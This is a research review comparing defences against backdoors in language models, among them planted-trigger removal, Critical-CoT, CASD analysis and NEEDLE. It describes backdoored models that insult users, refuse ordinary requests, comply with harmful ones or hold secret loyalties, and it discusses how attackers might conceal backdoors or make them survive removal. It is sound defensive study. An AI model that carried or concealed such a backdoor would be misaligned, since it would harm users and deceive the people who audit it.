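Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, propose MB-Defense, a method for developers who train on data that may be poisoned. The defender plants four triggers, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", each in 1% of the training data. Each trigger has its own payload, a meaningless string such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron".

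After this training, the defender takes 128 clean examples, small enough a set to check by hand, and makes a copy of each with every planted trigger. Let x be a clean input, y its normal response, x_d the input with a planted trigger, and y_d the meaningless string. The second stage minimises the average of

CE(x, y) − λ log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) )

CE is the usual loss on the clean example, π is the probability the model gives a response, and σ is a function that rises towards 1 as its input grows. The second term therefore rewards the model for giving the normal response a higher probability than the planted one when the trigger is present. Kim and Lee set λ, the weight of this term, to 0.1.

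The experiments tested two hidden behaviours, insulting the user and refusing ordinary requests, with an attacker who had poisoned 20% of the data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for Llama-2-7B on 218 instructions before and after the defence.

| Hidden trigger | Insults | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5 → 0.9 | 87.6 → 1.8 |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3 → 0.5 | 86.7 → 3.7 |
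| Sentence structure | 96.3 → 0.0 | 87.2 → 1.8 |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5 → 0.0 | 87.0 → 2.3 |

Qwen3-8B had similarly low final figures. MB-Defense also worked on a natural opening phrase, "As my personal assistant,", without changes to its settings. The drop in performance on ordinary instructions was more visible on Qwen3-8B. After the defence against the insult backdoors, it handled 77–81% of these instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on unpoisoned data.

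These results are good evidence of transfer because the planted triggers were all short strings, while two of the attacker's triggers had no fixed string, and the payloads also differed. Before the second stage, the planted triggers and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced each other's payloads, so the backdoors had partly merged.

The settings matter a great deal, however. The next table gives the ASR on Qwen3-1.7B with insults as the hidden payload.

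| Planted triggers | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | GPT-4o's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3 | 95.9 | 43.6 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 78.9 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 38.5 |

With one planted trigger, the defence removed three backdoors and greatly strengthened the fourth. With six, it raised the ASR of a rare-word backdoor that had hardly worked to 79%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many planted triggers teach the model a general rule to respond unusually to anything unusual in the input. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a single planted trigger also strengthened a backdoor.

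The amount of planted data also matters. When each planted trigger appeared in 0.1% of the data instead of 1%, the sentence-structure backdoor on Llama-2-7B kept an attack success rate of 83%.

As with CROW's strength, a real defender couldn't tune these settings by measuring the hidden trigger's ASR. They could plant a separate test backdoor and check whether it disappears, but settings chosen this way might not suit the attacker's backdoor.

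### Critical-CoT

*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) also uses invented triggers, but instead of planting a backdoor, it trains the model to notice suspicious phrases, say that it will ignore them, and answer normally. The method is meant for attacks on written reasoning. In a typical attack, the trigger makes the model solve an arithmetic problem correctly and then add a step that multiplies the answer by some number.

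The training takes three steps:

1. Insert one of about 50 invented triggers at a random position in each question. They include odd characters, strange phrases and natural ones such as "What do you think?"
2. Ask a clean model to find the trigger and answer the question without obeying it. Train the suspect model on these responses, but leave out the instruction to look for a trigger. Add clean questions with normal answers.
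3. Train the model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. For a triggered question, the worse response follows the backdoor. For a clean question, it raises a false alarm.

A model trained with only the first two steps raised false alarms on 13% of clean inputs. Adding the third step reduced this to 1%. About 1,000 training examples were enough for nearly the full effect.

Truong and Le tested backdoors introduced through fine-tuning in three models. The models added the malicious step to 84–99% of triggered problems without the defence and to fewer than 1% with it. They named the trigger in 79–99% of cases. With the defence, Qwen3-14B answered 92% of triggered grade-school arithmetic problems correctly, up from about 1–5%.

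Whether this carries over to unseen triggers is much less clear. Truong and Le describe their two main test triggers, "@_@" and "In arcane parlance", as unseen, but they also list both as examples of the invented triggers in the training data. A third test phrase, "In your opinion", isn't among those examples, and the model detected it 97.5% of the time. But elsewhere they name it as a phrase the defence teaches the model to ignore, so it may have been in the training data too.

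The test of "In your opinion" also appears to have used a different attack, in which the attacker puts poisoned worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The same is true of the tests that trained the defence on arithmetic and then applied it to multiple-choice questions, or the reverse. In those tests, the models detected 88–96% of the triggers. Noticing a pattern shown in the prompt is easier than noticing a trigger whose effect exists only in the weights.

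Critical-CoT should work best on triggers that a reader could point to in the text. Truong and Le acknowledge that they didn't test topics as triggers. A topic trigger is part of the question, so the model can't ignore it and still answer the question.

### Whether the payloads have to match

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the hidden payload, and they tested what happens when the defender does not. The hidden backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, while the planted one made it begin its answers to harmless requests with "You are stupid". Both triggers were fixed strings. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after the planted backdoor was removed.

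| Model | Hidden trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.80 → 61.62 | 100.00 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.83 → 48.48 | 99.50 → 2.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.83 → 83.84 | 100.00 → 0.50 |

The method removed the planted backdoor but left most of the hidden one. Iwahana and colleagues write that it barely reduced the hidden trigger's attack success rate. That is true for Mistral but understates the drop for Qwen, which was 34 points. Qwen's helpfulness also fell by one point, so some of that reduction may reflect general damage to the model.

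This seems to contradict *Backdoor Collapse*, whose method needs no knowledge of the payload. The next table compares the payloads in the main tests.

| Study | Hidden payload | Planted payload | Hidden ASR after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | The same | 0–7% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | An insult before a normal answer | 48–84% |
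| *Backdoor Collapse* | "Aha" before a sentiment label | "What can I say" | 0–9% |
| *Backdoor Collapse* | Complying with harmful requests | "What can I say" | At most about 8%, but 23% for a sentence structure |
| Kim and Lee | Insults or refusals | Meaningless words | 0–4% |
| Kim and Lee | Insults or refusals | Ordinary sentences | 11–80% |

The main Locphylax result is only a mild test of transfer between payloads. "Aha" and "What can I say" are both short, harmless phrases at the start of the response, and a model could easily replace one with the other. The 4.41% doesn't show that Locphylax works regardless of the payload.

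The tests on compliance are more relevant because "What can I say" has little in common with a harmful answer. Together with Kim and Lee's results, they suggest that the planted payload doesn't always have to match the hidden one. But when Kim and Lee replaced the meaningless words with ordinary sentences such as "The cat is chasing the mouse.", the defence often failed and the model became much worse at following instructions. They argue that an ordinary sentence is too close to normal responses, so training against it also suppresses normal writing.

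The type of request may explain the disagreement between the studies better than the payload does. In the failed test, by Iwahana and colleagues, the hidden backdoor acted on harmful requests and the planted one on harmless requests. The removal data taught the model to answer harmless questions politely, but nothing in it discouraged compliance with harmful requests. In the other two studies, the hidden and planted triggers appeared in the same kind of input, such as film reviews or general instructions. Iwahana and colleagues changed both the payload and the type of request, so their test can't show which change caused the failure.

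The planted payloads also differ in how much of the response they change. "What can I say" and the meaningless words replace the whole answer, so they could overwrite almost any hidden payload. "You are stupid" adds three words to an otherwise unchanged answer. A model could learn to add the insult without changing how it decides whether to comply.

An experiment could separate these explanations by planting "What can I say" on harmful requests in one copy of a backdoored model and on harmless requests in another. If only the first copy lost its hidden backdoor, the defender would need to know which requests the attacker had targeted, but not what the payload was. The clean data in *Backdoor Collapse* may already supply this knowledge, because data from the model's own task is likely to contain the requests on which the backdoor acts.

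For a defender who knows neither, Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different payloads and removing them together. They haven't tested this, and Kim and Lee's results with six triggers are a reason for caution. Iwahana and colleagues also haven't tested their defence against an attacker who designs a backdoor to work differently from the one a defender is likely to plant. The attacker wouldn't know the planted trigger, because the defender chooses it after receiving the model, but could probably guess that the defender would plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

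## When suppressing one trigger suppresses others

Studies of defender-planted backdoors disagree about whether the planted payload has to match the hidden one, and each compares only a few pairs. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues at the French institute Inria and the defence company Thales compared many more. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, removed one at a time and measured the effect on the other seven.

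### Eight backdoors in one model

The backdoors have four classes of payload, with two backdoors in each.

| Class | Payloads | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French, or in German | "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" (French) |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive, or negative | "Komerbi Gigil Iksuarpok" (negative) |
| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" | "Toska Meraki Tartle" (Bob) |
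| Letter case | Continue in capitals, or in lower case | "Chai Noor Strudel" (capitals) |

The experiment had three steps:

1. **Planting.** Cut a web text after 25 to 50 words, insert a trigger and continue with its payload. Each backdoor made up 1% of the training examples, and training lasted 50 updates.
2. **Removal.** Insert one of the triggers into 1% of a new set of texts, but keep each text's original continuation, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger. This took 20 updates.
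3. **Testing.** Add each of the eight triggers to 1,000 unseen texts and let the model write 25 tokens.

Each update used 1,024 sequences. If a sequence holds one example, planting took about 512 examples per backdoor and removal about 205.

The six models were Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Base models predict text but haven't learned to follow requests, and the training continued their pretraining, so the results may not carry over exactly to backdoors planted during fine-tuning.

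As a control, Bouger and colleagues also trained the backdoored model for 20 updates on the same kind of text without any triggers. This didn't lower the backdoors' attack success rate (ASR), so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results. The removals also did little general damage, as scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within about two points of the control's.

### Which removals spread to other backdoors

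On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as one might expect given their similar payloads. More surprisingly, removing either letter-case backdoor did too. Removing the other backdoors affected the French one much less, and removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost unchanged. Most of these effects were symmetric, so removing a language backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones.

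In all the models, the fixed sentences behaved differently from the other triggers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the "Bob" and "Alice" triggers still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed a backdoor from any other class. But removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, so removing them disturbs components that other backdoors need, but not the reverse.

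A simpler possibility is that training planted the fixed sentences more strongly. The "Bob" examples train the model on the same four words hundreds of times, whereas every French example continues differently. Planting "Bob" with fewer examples would help test this. The scoring is unlikely to be the cause, because it would have counted even a slightly altered sentence as a successful removal.

ConfGuard and BAIT are designed to find payloads that are fixed sentences. A defender might therefore use one of them to cover this gap, but that combination is untested.

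Suppression of other backdoors also increased with the learning rate of the removal training and with the share of removal texts that contained the trigger. A defender could therefore train harder, but wouldn't know when to stop because they couldn't measure the hidden backdoor's ASR.

### Cross Activation Shift Distance

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one backdoor also suppresses another when the two removals change the model in similar ways. They introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) to measure how similar the changes are.

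Let b be the target backdoor, such as French, and b′ the backdoor that the researchers actually removed. D_b is a set of texts that end with the trigger for b. For each component c of the model (an attention head or an MLP), the shift caused by removing b′ is

d_b′(c) = average of [1 − cos(h_before,c(x), h_after,c(x))] over the texts x in D_b

Here h_before and h_after are the component's activations at the last token before and after the removal. The researchers compute d_b(c) in the same way for a model from which they removed b itself. This is the reference, and the distance from it is

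CASD(b′, b) = Σ |d_b′(c) − d_b(c)|, summed over all components c

Suppose a model has three components, and removing French shifts them by (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) on texts with the French trigger. If removing German shifts them by (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) on the same texts, the CASD is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing "Bob" shifts them by (0.1, 0, 0.1), the CASD is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Removing German has an effect closer to that of removing French, so it should suppress French more than removing "Bob" does.

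The results on Llama-3.1-8B, which has far more components, fit this idea. The removals that suppressed French all ended with a CASD below 300. The relationship looked like a threshold, because the French ASR stayed high as a removal progressed, then fell sharply once the distance reached a critical point. When "Bob" was the target, no removal from another class came close enough to the reference, and the ASR for "Bob" stayed high.

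### How much the correlation explains

The researchers measured the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a higher remaining ASR. They describe the four figures for the Llama and Qwen models as means across backdoors, but three of them match the correlation they report for all backdoors pooled together. The last column gives the mean of the separate correlations for each backdoor.

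| Model | Reported correlation | Mean of separate correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.875 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.929 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.945 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.904 | 0.89 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.695 | 0.69 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.721 | 0.69 |

The two columns differ most for the smallest Llama and Qwen models, mainly because of the lower-case backdoor, which those models had barely learned. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the relationship is strong in both columns.

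Even so, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each point is one step of a removal run, and every run starts from an unchanged model, with a large distance and a high ASR. If both then fall during training, they will be correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. The final points of separate runs are more informative, but each target has only seven.

It is also unclear whether a small CASD causes suppression or results from it. A model that no longer responds to the French trigger will process triggered text as ordinary text, as the reference model does, and this could make the CASD small. The threshold pattern is some evidence against this explanation, because the CASD shrinks before the ASR falls.

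CASD also ignores the direction of each shift, whereas Iwahana and colleagues' Trigger-Activated Change keeps it. If one removal changes a component's activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another changes it from (1, 0) to (0, −1), both shifts equal 1, so the component adds nothing to the distance. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that similar shift profiles don't guarantee similar activations.

The main problem for a defender is that CASD needs a reference removal of the target backdoor. Both the reference and the test texts require that backdoor's trigger, and a defender who had the trigger could simply remove the backdoor. A defender can use CASD to help explain why a removal spread to a known backdoor, but not to certify that an unknown one is gone. Nor can a defender rely on one fixed threshold, because the threshold varies between models and between backdoors.

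Defenders could still apply CASD to backdoors they planted themselves. If two planted backdoors have to be removed in very different ways, removing both might also remove more of the unknown backdoors than removing two similar ones would.

### Backdoors from pretraining and later training

All eight backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models formed together, which may have led them to share components. The Gaperon models are a better test because their French and German backdoors date from the original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterwards.

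On Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor also removed the other, which fits the earlier finding that the two share attention heads. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors, and removing a language backdoor weakened the lower-case one. The distance threshold was higher for the two backdoors from pretraining.

The lower-case result is the closest this study comes to a real defence. One party planted a backdoor during pretraining, another later planted a second with a different payload, and removing the second weakened the first. But the researchers describe this effect for only one of the six later backdoors, lower case, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which payload to choose.

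Bouger and colleagues propose that a developer could use their finding as a kind of vaccination, planting known backdoors during pretraining and removing them later, or that someone who receives a finished model could plant and remove new ones. The second option may reduce general ability somewhat. After planting, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 74.7 to 70.0 on Qwen3-8B and from 60.3 to 54.0 on Qwen3-1.7B, though it rose from 43.3 to 50.0 on Gaperon-8B.

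The researchers attribute these changes to the web text, not the backdoors. That is plausible, but their control run can't confirm it because it started from the backdoored model.

### Suppression that spreads to refusal

Removing a backdoor can also suppress behaviour that the defender wants to keep. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, consider a defender who has already found the trigger. They find a backdoor direction by comparing average activations with and without the trigger, then edit the weights so that the edited layers add nothing along that direction. For a backdoor that slants sentiment, removing this direction alone made the model more harmful.

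This seems to happen because b overlaps with several directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In a backdoored Qwen3-4B model, most of the overlap lay outside the main refusal direction. This may help explain why Hughes and colleagues, who examined only the main direction, found little sign of tampering.

NEEDLE, the proposed method, therefore protects four refusal directions. If the columns of R are those directions and W is a matrix that writes to the model's activations, the edit is

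u = b − RRᵀb

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

In a two-dimensional example, b = (0.6, 0.8), the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and W has the single column (2, 1). Then u = (0, 0.8), bᵀW = 2 and ‖u‖² = 0.64, so the edit subtracts (0, 2.5) and leaves (2, −1.5). The new column has no component along b (0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0), and its refusal component is still 2.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson report that the method gave a lower average attack success rate than the other defences they tested, with little change in safety. The method requires a known trigger, so it could be used only after a search had found one. The overlap with refusal also matters for defences against unknown triggers, because a removal broad enough to suppress several backdoors might also affect refusal. The experiment by Bouger and colleagues can't test this because it used base models, which haven't had safety training.

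### Whether the model learned to ignore odd words

Each of the eight triggers is a sequence of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text. The removal examples show one such sequence followed by a normal continuation, so the model could learn a general rule to ignore strange words. That rule would suppress other triggers of the same form, but not triggers based on writing style or topic. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the transfer.

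A rule about strange words probably doesn't explain all of the suppression. Such a rule should affect every trigger, but the "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors survived most removals. A difference in strength between backdoors could account for that, but not easily for the results on French, where the target backdoor stayed the same and the removals all used triggers of one form. Removing the letter-case backdoors suppressed the French backdoor and removing the "Bob" backdoor didn't, so the payload evidently matters too.

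In the only test that changed the trigger's form, Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emoji. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Some suppression can therefore spread between strings that look quite different. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of payloads and suggest that French and letter case would have been a better pair. Ten emoji are still an odd string inserted into normal text, so this test does not cover triggers based on style, sentence structure or topic.

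In their main tests, Iwahana and colleagues instead varied the form of the trigger and kept the payload the same. The next table arranges the main results by what the removed and hidden backdoors had in common. The figures are the hidden backdoor's ASR after the defence.

| | Same payload | Different payload |
|---|---|---|
| Same form of trigger | Iwahana and colleagues: 0–2% | Iwahana and colleagues: 48–84%. Bouger and colleagues: from near 0% to near 100%, depending on the pair |
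| Different form of trigger | Iwahana and colleagues: 0–7% | Kim and Lee: 0–2% on Llama-2-7B. *Backdoor Collapse*: 23% for a sentence structure |

Kim and Lee's results, in the bottom-right cell, are among the best in the table, but they should be the worst if form and payload each contributed to transfer. Their results depended heavily on how many triggers they planted and which payload they chose. The studies also used different models, requests and training methods, so comparing the cells can't show whether form or payload matters more.

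### An experiment that varies both

To separate the effects of form and payload, researchers would need to vary both in the same model. They could choose four forms of trigger (rare words, a style, a sentence structure and a topic) and four harmless payloads (French, capitals, a fixed sentence and refusal of ordinary requests). The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Plant each of the 16 combinations in its own copy of the model, and adjust the training until all have a similar ASR.
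2. Make 16 copies of each of these models. In each copy, plant a second backdoor from one of the 16 combinations, with a new trigger, and remove it again.
3. Measure the ASR of the first backdoor, and compare it with that of a copy that had the same amount of training without the second backdoor.

This gives 16 × 16 = 256 runs. The two backdoors have the same form and payload in 16 runs, share only the form in 48, share only the payload in 48, and share neither in 144. If removal works mainly by teaching the model to ignore a form, the remaining ASR should be lower in runs that share only the form than in runs that share neither. If it works mainly through the payload, the remaining ASR should be lower in runs that share only the payload than in runs that share neither.

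All the backdoors should act on the same kind of request, because a difference in request type may explain the earlier failure across payloads. Researchers should also test unpoisoned models on the restyled requests, in case the restyling alone changes the response.

The computing time is manageable. Iwahana and colleagues took less than eight minutes to plant and remove a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model. At eight minutes each, 256 runs would take about 34 hours on one GPU, plus the time for the first backdoors and the testing.

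The ToxScreen models of Hughes and colleagues could provide part of the first step, but their backdoors vary greatly in strength. The models also don't cover every combination of trigger and behaviour, because negativity about a named person is paired only with its own trigger.

### Whether planted test backdoors are realistic

Even a complete experiment of this kind would use backdoors planted quickly and cheaply. In their companion post, Hughes and colleagues argue that such backdoors differ from those a capable attacker would use. A backdoor is worth defending against only if the backdoored model would pass a normal audit, because otherwise nobody would deploy it. Models backdoored by simple fine-tuning often fail such an audit, since the fine-tuning can make them much easier to jailbreak and change their scores on a test of truthfulness.

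Hughes and colleagues also object that most studies assume one specific phrase triggers one specific behaviour. They think this gives too little weight to models' growing awareness of their own situation. They announced a second post on the gap between this research and realistic threats.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that secret loyalties differ from the backdoors usually studied in experiments, where the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person or group without disclosing it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes work by Kwon and colleagues that places these threats on two scales. The first covers what activates the behaviour, from a narrow trigger to the model's continuous judgement of its circumstances. The second covers the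 behaviour itself, from one set action to actions the model chooses.

Bouger and colleagues' eight backdoors are all near the narrow end of both scales. A model that chooses its own actions has no single payload for a defender to copy, so it is unclear what the defender would plant and remove. One of the agenda's five research directions is to measure how well existing defences work against secret loyalties.

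Hughes and colleagues justify using simple backdoors as a baseline by arguing that a defence that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. This is a good reason to run such tests, but passing them does not show that a defence will work on more sophisticated backdoors. A defence that stops three rare words from acting as triggers may still fail against a trigger that depends on the model's situation.

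The argument is also sometimes wrong about failures. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues, which compares a suspect model with a copy trained on ordinary prompts, did worse on arbitrary strings than on a topic, although a string is the simpler trigger. Crude backdoors can also be harder to find, because tokens other than the trigger may set them off. In some ToxScreen models, random tokens often produced the payload too. A short trigger would stand out more if the attacker had poisoned the model more carefully.

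### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A capable attacker could also design a backdoor to survive a particular defence. Bouger and colleagues warn that their results might help someone build a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes, so that removing common backdoors wouldn't affect it. Neither they nor Iwahana and colleagues test such an attack, so the low attack success rates after removal in both studies apply only to backdoors that weren't designed to resist removal.

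There is some evidence on how hard it is to hide a backdoor from other kinds of defence. Hughes and colleagues trained models to stay close to the original on clean inputs while they learned the backdoor. The aim was to leave less trace for detectors that look for changes in a model's normal behaviour. The results depended on the payload:

- For negative sentiment, the average ASR was about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding the Llama-3.1-8B models, which the training had ruined.
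- For compliance with harmful requests, the average ASR was about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained without this constraint.

The constraint also roughly doubled the computing power the attacker needed. These figures measure how hard such backdoors are to plant, not whether detectors would miss them.

Other attempts at concealment weakened the backdoor only in some cases, so defenders can't count on that effect. Khilar's adapted attacker hid the trigger from a search of the weights without weakening the backdoor, but hiding from the method of Haselhorst and colleagues at least halved the attack success rate.

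Testing the removal methods in this way would be fairly simple. The attacker, knowing exactly how the defence works but not which trigger the defender will plant, would train the hidden backdoor to survive practice runs of the defence. The defender would then choose a new trigger and run the defence once, without measuring the hidden backdoor's ASR or adjusting any settings to lower it.
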